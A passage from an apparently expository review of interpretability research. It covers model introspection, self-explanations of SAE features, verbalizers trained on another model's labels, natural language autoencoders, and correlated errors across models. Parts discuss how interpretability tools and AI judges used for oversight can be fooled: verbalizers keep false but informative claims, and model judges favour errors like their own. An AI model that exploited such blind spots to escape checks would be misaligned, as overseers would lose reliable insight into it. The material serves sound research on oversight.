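When Lindsey injected random vectors, the model detected only 9 in 100, even at a much higher strength. The words it named for random vectors and reversed concept vectors, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", formed no clear pattern. He suspects that the model made these words up, although it may still have detected that something was there.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found stronger evidence that detecting a vector and naming it are different abilities. They tested 821 concepts on large versions of Qwen and Llama. When Qwen noticed an injected vector but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The models' default words therefore overlap when they can't identify the vector. If both misidentified the same concept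 and their errors were otherwise independent, both would say "apple" about 16% of the time. Qwen's other wrong answers also tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.

In Lindsey's experiments, one variant of Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported thoughts when no concept had been injected, and "apple" was one of its two most common answers. This is more direct evidence of a verbal prior than the stock phrases in feature labels, because the researchers knew which concept, if any, they had injected. But these models were naming a supposed thought in one word, and a labeller describing an unrelated feature should not be expected to answer "apple". The labeller's default descriptions could overlap with the target model's more or less than these words do.

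Qwen's wrong guesses also came earlier than its correct ones. They appeared about 12 words into its response, while correct guesses appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model starts from its default answer and names the right concept only if the continuing injection is strong enough to change that answer.

A model can have an internal state that it doesn't report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B. The share of injected states it reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain state" changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable inside it, but the rate at which the model reported the state rarely exceeded the rate in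 matched controls. A self-explanation that leaves something out may therefore reflect what training has taught the model to say.

These findings are only partly relevant to the self-explanations that Kharlapenko and colleagues produced. Lindsey does not count a report as introspection if it only translates an internal state directly into words, and Kharlapenko and colleagues' prompt requires no more than that. If a vector makes "bread" more likely and the prompt requires a word, the model can say "bread" without recognising anything about its own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* makes the same point, and finds that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different mechanisms. A model does not need to introspect to give an informative self-explanation, and being able to introspect may not stop it from adding details of its own.

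### Tracing the words to their source

Chen and colleagues offer a way to tell which words in a self-explanation depend on the vector. Their example is an activation that the model describes as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation might account for the whole sentence, or only for "Mount Everest", with the rest following from those two words. They give each token $t_i$ a relevancy score:

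$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, \mathbf{h}) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

The first term is the token's probability given the prompt $I$, the earlier words of the answer $t_{<i}$ and the inserted vector $\mathbf{h}$. The second is its probability without the vector. A large difference means that the vector made the token more likely.

Suppose the model describes feature 20,417 as "a bill that someone has failed to pay on time". The probability of "bill" is 0.30 with the vector and 0.01 without it. Its score is the difference, 0.29, so the vector had a large effect. Later in the sentence, the probability of "pay" is 0.97 with the vector and 0.95 without it. Its score is only 0.02, because almost any model would write "pay" after "a bill that someone has failed to".

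The score doesn't show whether "bill" describes the feature. The vector would raise the probability of "bill" if the direction contained information about bills, but also if it represented lateness in general and the model chose the most familiar example. A low score is also ambiguous, because the direction could carry information about payment that the earlier words had already made obvious.

When a model explains its own SAE feature, the feature's vector can supply the general subject and sometimes a particular word. The model's verbal prior can supply the familiar example, the facts that usually go with it and the form of a dictionary definition. If the vector is inserted at the wrong scale, the prior can supply nearly everything. Text from outside the feature enters only through the prompt, unless researchers insert an activation from a real passage or add passages themselves.

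For feature 20,417, "late" would be the part most likely to come from the direction, and "bill" the part most open to doubt.

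## Self-explanations trained on text that another language model wrote

Models are unreliable at describing inserted vectors without specific training, so several research groups now train them to do it. Training takes many thousands of vectors paired with good descriptions. People have never written that many, so the researchers use text from another language model. Suppose a labeller has written "references to overdue payments" for dozens of features that resemble feature 20,417. A target model trained on those labels may write "overdue payments" for feature 20,417 too, because that was the usual answer in training, and its self-explanation would then share the label's error.

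### Learning to write the labels

Belinda Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way. They insert a feature's direction into a short question about its meaning and fine-tune the model to answer with the feature's Neuronpedia label. The training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,\ell}\left[\log p\left(D_i \mid \Pi_\ell \mathbf{w}_i, \ell\right)\right],$$

where $D_i$ is the label of feature $i$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction and $\ell$ is its layer. The matrix $\Pi_\ell$ translates the direction for describing models whose activations differ in form from the target's. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the exact words of the label. The passages that activate the feature don't appear in it.

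What this does to the labeller's mistakes depends on how regular they are. Suppose the training data contain many features that track lateness in general and have similar directions, and the labeller wrote "overdue payments" for 80% of them and "lateness" for the rest. If the trained model gives "overdue payments" a probability of $q$ and "lateness" a probability of $1-q$, its average loss in choosing between them is

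$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$. A model that returns its most probable answer will then write "overdue payments" every time, even for the features that the labeller described correctly.

Training on labels can remove a labeller's scattered mistakes, but it tends to preserve the habitual ones. If the labeller correctly wrote "lateness" for 60% of these features and a different wrong description for each of the others, "lateness" would be the most probable answer, and the trained model would write it even where the label was wrong.

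Li and colleagues give an example of the trained model correcting a feature's label. The feature fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label describes technical terms about computational processes, while the trained model described phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts.

The researchers held out 1,550 features from the training data to compare several describing models trained on the same labels. They also tested descriptions of whole activations from ordinary text, which have no Neuronpedia labels and were not in the training data.

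| Source of the description | Similarity to the label | Simulator score, SAE features | Simulator score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The target's descriptions predicted the features' activations slightly better than the labels it had learned from did. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. We would expect this result if training averaged out the labels' scattered mistakes.

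On the held-out features, Qwen, a model from a different company, was only 5.9 points behind the target on similarity to the label and 4.5 points behind on the simulator score. On whole activations it was 28.6 points behind, and it did worse than the untrained self-explanations, which scored 43.3. The last two columns use the same kind of score, so most of the wider gap must come from the switch from SAE features to whole activations. Qwen had learned to write suitable labels for SAE features without learning to interpret Llama's activations in general. Measuring only similarity to the labels would not have revealed this, because Qwen reached 92% of the target's score on that measure.

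The instruction-tuned version of Llama wrote explanations that resembled the labels at least as closely as the target model's did, but they predicted the activations less well. Similarity was a poor guide to accuracy, as it had been with the borrowed labels.

The simulator score has a weakness too, because Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels. If "overdue payments" is the usual label for features that activate on lateness in general, the simulator could learn to predict activation on text about late trains from that phrase, and the wrong label would score well. But the score still depends on the feature's real activations, so a description unrelated to the feature would score badly.

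The researchers also read 100 of the trained model's descriptions that the judge had given the lowest possible score. They attributed 43.5% of these cases to poor labels, about 28% to errors by the trained model, and the rest to the judge or to features that fire too rarely to describe well. The trained model therefore doesn't copy every bad label. But this check, like that of Kharlapenko and colleagues, covered only disagreements between descriptions and labels, so it would have missed any habitual error that the model had learned from the labels.

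### What privileged access explains

Li and colleagues attribute the target's lead over Qwen to privileged access. They hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. If they are right, a trained self-explanation contains information about the feature that an imitation of labels would lack, so its agreement with the label is stronger evidence for the label.

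Their best evidence comes from two tasks in which no language model wrote the correct answers. In the first, the researchers ran the target model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced one stretch of its activations with activations from a sentence about Rome, and recorded whether the model's answer changed and to what. They then trained models to predict the result. Qwen predicted its own results exactly in 64.0% of cases, while Llama predicted Qwen's in 54.1%. In the second task, the models predicted how an answer would change if a hint were removed from a multiple-choice question. Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. With Llama as the target, Llama did better than Qwen on both tasks. A shared style of description can't explain these results, because the correct answers came from running the target model.

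However, the results don't show that the models read the inserted activations particularly well. Qwen still scored 59.9% on the first task when the researchers trained it without an inserted activation, which is more than Llama scored with one. Much of Qwen's advantage may come from knowing how it would respond to the text.

How well a model describes the target's features seems to depend on how similar its activations are to the target's. Llama-3-8B's activations are about 97% similar to those of the target, Llama-3.1-8B, on the researchers' measure, and it described the target's features as well as the target did. Qwen's similarity was close to zero. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 on whole activations when its translating matrix started from random numbers, but 33.8 when the researchers first trained the matrix to match the two models' activations. Li and colleagues also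 conclude that better alignment between activations leads to better descriptions.

This kind of access may help a model pick up the labeller's habits, and it doesn't protect the model from them. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% and 80% of its final performance on the two tests with SAE features, while Qwen reached 35% and 24%. A model that reads directions easily needs fewer examples to learn what they mean, and presumably fewer to learn which phrases the labeller tends to use for them.

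The agreement also varies with the target model. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, its similarity to the Neuronpedia labels was only 43.5. It again did better than Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 34.5, but this time the target's instruction-tuned version scored highest, at 57.1, even though its activations may match the target's slightly less well. They attribute this to the abilities that instruction tuning adds.

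### Filtering the labels first

Meng and colleagues tried to keep bad labels out of the training data. Their system, SAEVerbalizer, adds a feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model and fine-tunes only the layers after that point. A language model scored each Neuronpedia label on whether the feature's top passages share a coherent pattern, whether the label is specific, and whether the passages consistently support it. Only labels that scored well enough went into training.

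The filter should remove labels that misdescribe their passages, but it would keep "references to overdue payments", which is specific and fits every top passage for feature 20,417. The filter uses the same passages as the labeller, so it can't detect a mistake that comes from how researchers chose those passages.

The best version used a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues measured how often its descriptions agreed with the Neuronpedia labels on three sets of features that had all passed the filter or a stricter one.

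| Training examples | Standard filter | Strict filter, early features | Strict filter, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% | 41.3% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% | 49.2% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% |

"Early" features are the low-numbered ones, which the SAE's training prioritises. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 examples. The SAE has about 262,000 features, so the model can't have achieved this by memorising them individually. It may have learned how to interpret an inserted direction, how Neuronpedia labels are usually worded, or both. The same uncertainty applies to Pepper and colleagues' adapter, since most of its gain came from a vector that was identical for every feature.

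Some of SAEVerbalizer's descriptions differ from the labels in ways that suggest it actually uses the feature's direction. For a feature whose strongest token is always "forever", the label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer wrote "forever". For another, which peaks on "lively" in passages about debates, music and places, the label described energetic social activities and SAEVerbalizer wrote "lively atmosphere". Both descriptions are closer than the labels to the word that activates the feature. But Meng and colleagues selected these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often the system improves on a label.

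Meng and colleagues also reversed the sign of some directions. A reversed direction is not a feature of the SAE and need not represent the opposite concept, but the system still gave it a tidy description. "Lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events" became "dates and years". They take this as evidence that the output depends on the direction's sign, which seems right. The result also means that a fluent, label-like answer is no evidence that the vector represents anything the target model uses.

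A description from a model other than the target can also match the labels. Meng and colleagues trained a linear map from the activations of smaller Gemma models to those of the 27-billion-parameter one, so that the large verbalizer could describe the smaller models' features. Its descriptions of the 1-billion-parameter model's features agreed with the labels for 17.4% of the features in the last test set, compared with 14.7% for a verbalizer built from the small model itself. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the model's own verbalizer did better, at 39.4% compared with 32.1% for the large one.

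Meng and colleagues warn that SAEVerbalizer may inherit errors from the labels and that its output needs independent validation. A similar system, SAEExplainer, adds a training stage guided by the features' activations, which could correct some inherited errors.

### Descriptions that a second model turns back into numbers

Another method avoids feature labels and relies on a round trip from numbers to words and back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, apply it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes several short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce

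$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2\right],$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2\right]},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains the reasoning: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

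The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text degenerated into garble while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on descriptions of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer learned to write each description from an activation taken at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. After this training, the two models already explained 30% to 40% of the variance.

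Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the starting summaries without receiving the activation. Its prompt asked for the four or five features of the text that a language model would use to predict what comes next, so the summaries are guesses about a model's internal state based on the text that model had read. The researchers admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that the summaries introduce "unknown biases". They used mostly ordinary text rather than conversations, hoping this would make the biases more benign, but they did not carefully study whether it did.

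The researchers observe that the summaries' style, with its short paragraphs and topic headings, persists through the later training. Some of the content seems to persist as well. The prompt required the last item in every summary to describe the very end of the text, and in the paper's example from a rhyming couplet, the trained verbalizer's explanation still ends with a paragraph about the final token.

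### What reconstruction can correct

A simple case shows which mistakes the loss discourages. Let $\mathbf{h}_1$ come from a sentence about late rent and $\mathbf{h}_2$ from one about a late train, and suppose that they are equally common. If the verbalizer describes both as "an overdue bill", the reconstructor can do no better than return the midpoint between them. Its squared error is then

$$\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2) \right\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2 \rVert^2$$

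in each case. The error disappears if the verbalizer uses a different description for each activation and the reconstructor learns which is which. But the second description could be "a late train" or "an unpaid parking fine", and the loss would be zero either way. Reconstruction penalises descriptions that confuse two activations, and it has no objection to a description that is consistently wrong.

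In practice, both models start as language models that already connect "late train" with late trains, so the true description should be easier for them to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence of this by deleting individual claims from the explanations. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one, so some false claims were improving the reconstruction. The trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

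The verbalizers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. If true claims are more useful, the rate should have fallen as training gradually replaced the false ones. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about details. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the passage never mentions.

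Despite this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report generally strong agreement between the explanations and SAE features. They add that this agreement is hard to measure precisely because the explanations are often more specific than the broad concepts that SAE features tend to capture. That difference may be why the explanations can agree strongly with the features and still often make false claims. For example, a feature for Korean history would fit a general statement about a Korean dynasty and a false statement about one of its kings equally well.

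SAE features also need labels before they can support a claim in words. When a language model writes the labels, some of their agreement with a verbalizer trained on Claude's summaries could come from habits the two models share.

One experiment gives better evidence that the explanations contain real information. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the verbalizer's explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed every rabbit in the explanation to a mouse and edited related words like "carrot" to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method succeeded only about half the time.

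The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment rules out this explanation in a different case. A system prompt told the model that it would be rewarded for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations made the model give odd numbers more often, although the edit added no numbers. These tests depend on what the target model does next, so two language models could not pass them just by describing things the same way.

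The explanations also helped the researchers work out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies remained in the original language.

### Changing the starting summaries

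Other researchers tested how much the verbalizer depends on its starting summaries, which Claude wrote. They applied Anthropic's published training code to Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model, and changed only those summaries.

First, the researchers added the same sentence to every summary, a call to destroy Carthage in the style of the Roman senator Cato. After the preparatory stage, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence, but the main training removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Next, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. This took a little longer to disappear, with 9% of explanations still mentioning Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The researchers attribute the removal to the text's length limit, since words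 that don't help the reconstructor take up space that other words could use.

In the third experiment, Claude was told to make every statement false but related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that the verbalizer trained on these statements made about 1,000 new texts, with a normally trained verbalizer for comparison.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained, before and after main training | True claims, before and after main training |
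|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The verbalizer that started from false summaries ended up with almost the same reconstruction score, and over 99% of its claims were still false. The normal verbalizer became less truthful as its reconstructions improved.

This is close to what we would expect from the example of the late train. A sentence about Carthage that appears in every explanation gives the reconstructor no information, so training removes it. But training can keep a false statement that varies with the text, because it can be informative. The labeller's mistake about feature 20,417 is a statement of this kind. The phrase "overdue payments" is wrong, but if the verbalizer uses it whenever the activation represents lateness, the reconstructor can learn that it stands for lateness.

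The researchers offer another explanation, which doesn't require the false claims to carry any information. The paragraphs before the last one might be false simply because the reconstructor barely uses them. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words matter most for reconstruction. A verbalizer trained on only the final paragraph of each summary still explained 67% of the variance. On either account, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

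Anthropic's larger verbalizers are more truthful than this. The same researchers counted 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes as true, 28% of those about named people and things, and 24% of those about details. Its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than Qwen's. The results of the experiments with false summaries may not hold for models of that size.

### From explanations back to feature labels

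Natural language autoencoders are trained on whole activations, but people have also used their verbalizers to describe SAE features. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* compares two verbalizers' descriptions of 45 feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's own verbalizer described the original directions, and one trained for Gemma 3 27B described them after a linear map moved them into Gemma's space. The two sets of descriptions were much closer to each other than to descriptions of a random direction.

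Both verbalizers had the same kind of training, so a common style would make any two of their descriptions somewhat alike. The random direction controls for that, so the remaining similarity must come from the features. But the control removes only similarities common to descriptions of all directions. If both verbalizers had learned to call lateness "overdue payments", that shared error would still count towards the remaining similarity.

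Another small experiment made feature labels from the verbalizer's explanations. For each of 40 features in Gemma 3 27B, a researcher took the five top passages and cut each one off at the token where the feature was most active. The Gemma verbalizer explained the activation at that token, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the five explanations into a label. For comparison, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a label directly from the five passages.

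Labels built from the verbalizer's explanations often described the state of a sentence, with phrases such as "incomplete syntactic structures" and "truncated phrases requiring completion", while labels written from the passages named concrete things, such as currency symbols or particular word endings. One model wrote both sets of labels from the same passages, so the difference probably comes from the explanations.

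The preference for syntax may come from the summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. The prompt for them listed feature types as inspiration, starting with "Syntactic/structural constraints", with an unclosed parenthesis as the example. The idea could have passed from the prompt into the summaries, then the verbalizer, and then the labels. This is an inference from the similar wording, and nobody appears to have tested it. A simpler explanation is that the target model predicts the next word, so its activation at the point where a passage breaks off may really contain information about an unfinished phrase.

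The scores don't show which labels were better. On fuzzing and detection, both sets scored close to chance, and about 40% of the labels in each set were closer in meaning to passages that didn't activate the feature than to passages that did. The researcher came to doubt how the experiment divided the data. The labels came from the five strongest passages, and the tests used the next ten, which often had little to do with either label. One feature's top three passages were about making money on Redbubble, a website that prints designs to order. The label written from the passages was about the word "Redbubble", and the one built from explanations was about guides to selling online. Neither label covers the feature's eighth passage, an article about an Indian bandit.

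## Favoured descriptions and blind spots common to both texts

A verbalizer trained on a labeller's text can copy the labeller's mistakes. A target model without this training can't copy them, but it may still make the same ones because both models learned from much the same books and websites. Nobody appears to have counted how often a labeller and such a target make the same mistake about the same feature. Researchers have measured shared errors on other tasks, and some of their results are relevant here.

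### Wrong answers that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

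Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or were more accurate. The researchers' regression for HELM implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. If one were instead a standard deviation less accurate than average, the figure would fall to about 58%. Researchers often pair a strong labeller with a small target such as Gemma 2B, and these should share fewer errors than two leading models would. The overlap may grow as researchers study more capable targets.

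Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so a measure of similar errors has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, based on the probabilities they give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose that two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If they in fact agree on 90%, then $\kappa_p$ is about 0.46. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that this measure rose with accuracy, even between models from different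 developers.

They also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A language model that screens feature labels, as in Meng and colleagues' filter, may therefore accept a mistake it would have made itself.

Later studies found similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of different small models correlated at 0.59 even when they made rough numerical estimates with no options to choose from. Models from the same family did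 not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families, so choosing a labeller from a different company may not reduce shared errors much.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models classified 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. In about half of the errors on these items, the model answered "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the whole set. The models seem to share a default answer, somewhat like a favoured phrase, as we would expect if they had similar priors.

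These percentages do not measure how often a label and a self-explanation share an error. That rate is probably lower, mainly because all the models in these studies received the same question, whereas a labeller and a target receive different evidence. Multiple-choice questions supply tempting wrong options, but a model describing a feature has to produce its own wrong answer. A faulty answer key can also make two correct models look as if they share a mistake.

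### Favourite answers to open questions

Models also resemble each other in how they respond to open-ended tasks, and describing a feature is one such task. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and measured similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

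Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

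Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Two answers drawn at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time, although the request didn't call for one. This is an extreme case, since answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied, so favourite answers depend partly on the prompt.

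Choosing a river as a metaphor for time isn't a mistake, because there is no correct metaphor, and the request contains no evidence that could favour a different answer. A model describing a feature usually has some evidence, so the river example is most relevant to features with confusing passages, or to vectors that researchers insert at too low a scale.

### What a model can put into words

An average rate of shared error can hide large differences between kinds of feature. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language-model judges, distinguishes judges that fail together in general from those that fail together on a vulnerable subgroup of cases. For self-explanations, one such subgroup may be the features that a model uses but doesn't readily put into words.

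*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, presents a method for finding what Claude models can readily say. The researchers estimate how a small change to an activation affects the model's output, both immediately and later in the text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

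Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The researchers average over a thousand texts, so effects specific to one context largely cancel out. They then multiply $J_\ell$ by the matrix that scores possible next tokens, which gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider", for example, makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that combine a few of these directions, typically no more than 25.

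The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but it seems to determine most of what the model can report. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, which typically carried 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, scaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials.

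They also injected each part into the model and asked whether it detected a thought. The J-space part usually led the model to name the concept, while the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

Few SAE features have directions that align with the J-space. The rest mostly track syntax and what the researchers call bookkeeping, such as the length of a line. If an untrained model can't report these features, its explanations of them will have to come mainly from its verbal prior. But this is an extrapolation, because the reporting experiments used vectors for ordinary concepts. A trained verbalizer may also be able to describe what an untrained model can't report. One natural language autoencoder led to many labels about "incomplete syntactic structures", which suggests that some verbalizers can describe syntax.

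What a model can report also depends on the question. The researchers gave Claude a passage leading up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not prominent in the J-space. When asked which part of speech came next, Claude answered correctly, and "adjective" appeared in the J-space at three points in the same passage.

Line length gave a similar result. The model could continue a passage with line breaks in about the right places without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". They replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. This changed the model's answer to "65" but did not affect where it broke its lines.

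Kharlapenko and colleagues ask the model for the meaning of a word, which does little to elicit a part of speech or a count. A different question might elicit more, although the Claude experiments used whole passages, which provide much more context than an isolated feature direction.

### Which text misses what

A labeller can miss grammar for a different reason. Its passages show the grammatical pattern and it can use the word "adjective", but it may tend to describe the topic instead. This may have happened with the feature Grindrod found, whose label described physical actions, while he saw verbs that take a body part. If the target can't report the grammar and the labeller omits it, both texts may describe the topic of the strongest examples, and the judge will count them as a match even though the omissions have different causes.

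Spelling is more often a problem for the self-explanation alone. For a feature that responded to the letters "Char", an untrained model defined words beginning with those letters. A labeller can see repeated letters in the marked tokens, and labellers often describe such patterns. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Claude Sonnet labelled 5,238 features of Gemma 3 27B, and a second language model classified 1,413 of the labels (27%) as describing spelling, script, formatting or specific tokens.

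Researchers can also detect some single-word features without relying on either text. EleutherAI put a word that activates a feature among 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature still fired. If it fires in most of these sequences, it depends little on the surrounding context. Early layers of GPT-2 contained a substantial share of such features.

A few features respond to a token's position in the text rather than to any word. Both texts would probably omit this, since the labeller receives short excerpts that don't show how far into the document each one began, and a question about meaning doesn't prompt the target to mention position. But EleutherAI found that these features make up less than 0.1% of any layer it examined, so they can account for very few shared errors.

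A label is more likely than a self-explanation to omit a feature's effects on the model's output, as with the feature that promoted "she" and "her". Inserting the feature's direction to get a self-explanation also makes the promoted words more likely to appear in it. However, the model might present such a word as the feature's meaning without explaining that the feature promotes it.

Both texts could fail when a feature tracks something with no common name. Claude Sonnet's labels for Gemma features include "border", "damage" and "political", and an unfamiliar pattern would be hard to express so briefly. A self-explanation written as a dictionary definition can be longer, but the model may still describe the nearest familiar concept instead. There is little direct evidence on this, partly because the J-space method works only with concepts that a single token can express.

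Gaps in only one of the two texts help anyone comparing them, because they tend to produce disagreements. These gaps may explain some of the disagreements in which Kharlapenko and colleagues found that only one text was right.

### Labels outside English

A label such as "political leaders" seems to apply in any language. Sripad Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tested whether features with such labels respond to the same content in Serbian. Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so Karne could change the script without changing the words.

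Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. For each sentence he selected features that fired on the English original and on a Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose labels described content. He then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence. The results for Gemma 3 27B, with labels by Claude Sonnet, were:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Ratio of Cyrillic to Latin |
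|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian, averaged over its two scripts, about four times as often as reworded English. They also missed Cyrillic more often than Latin, and that difference can't be due to meaning. The 95% confidence interval for the Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio is 1.23 to 1.48. At layer 16, the earliest layer tested, the interval includes 1, so script has no clear effect there.

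Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text most common in training. English is the main language of roughly 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. Serbian is also more often written in the Latin alphabet.

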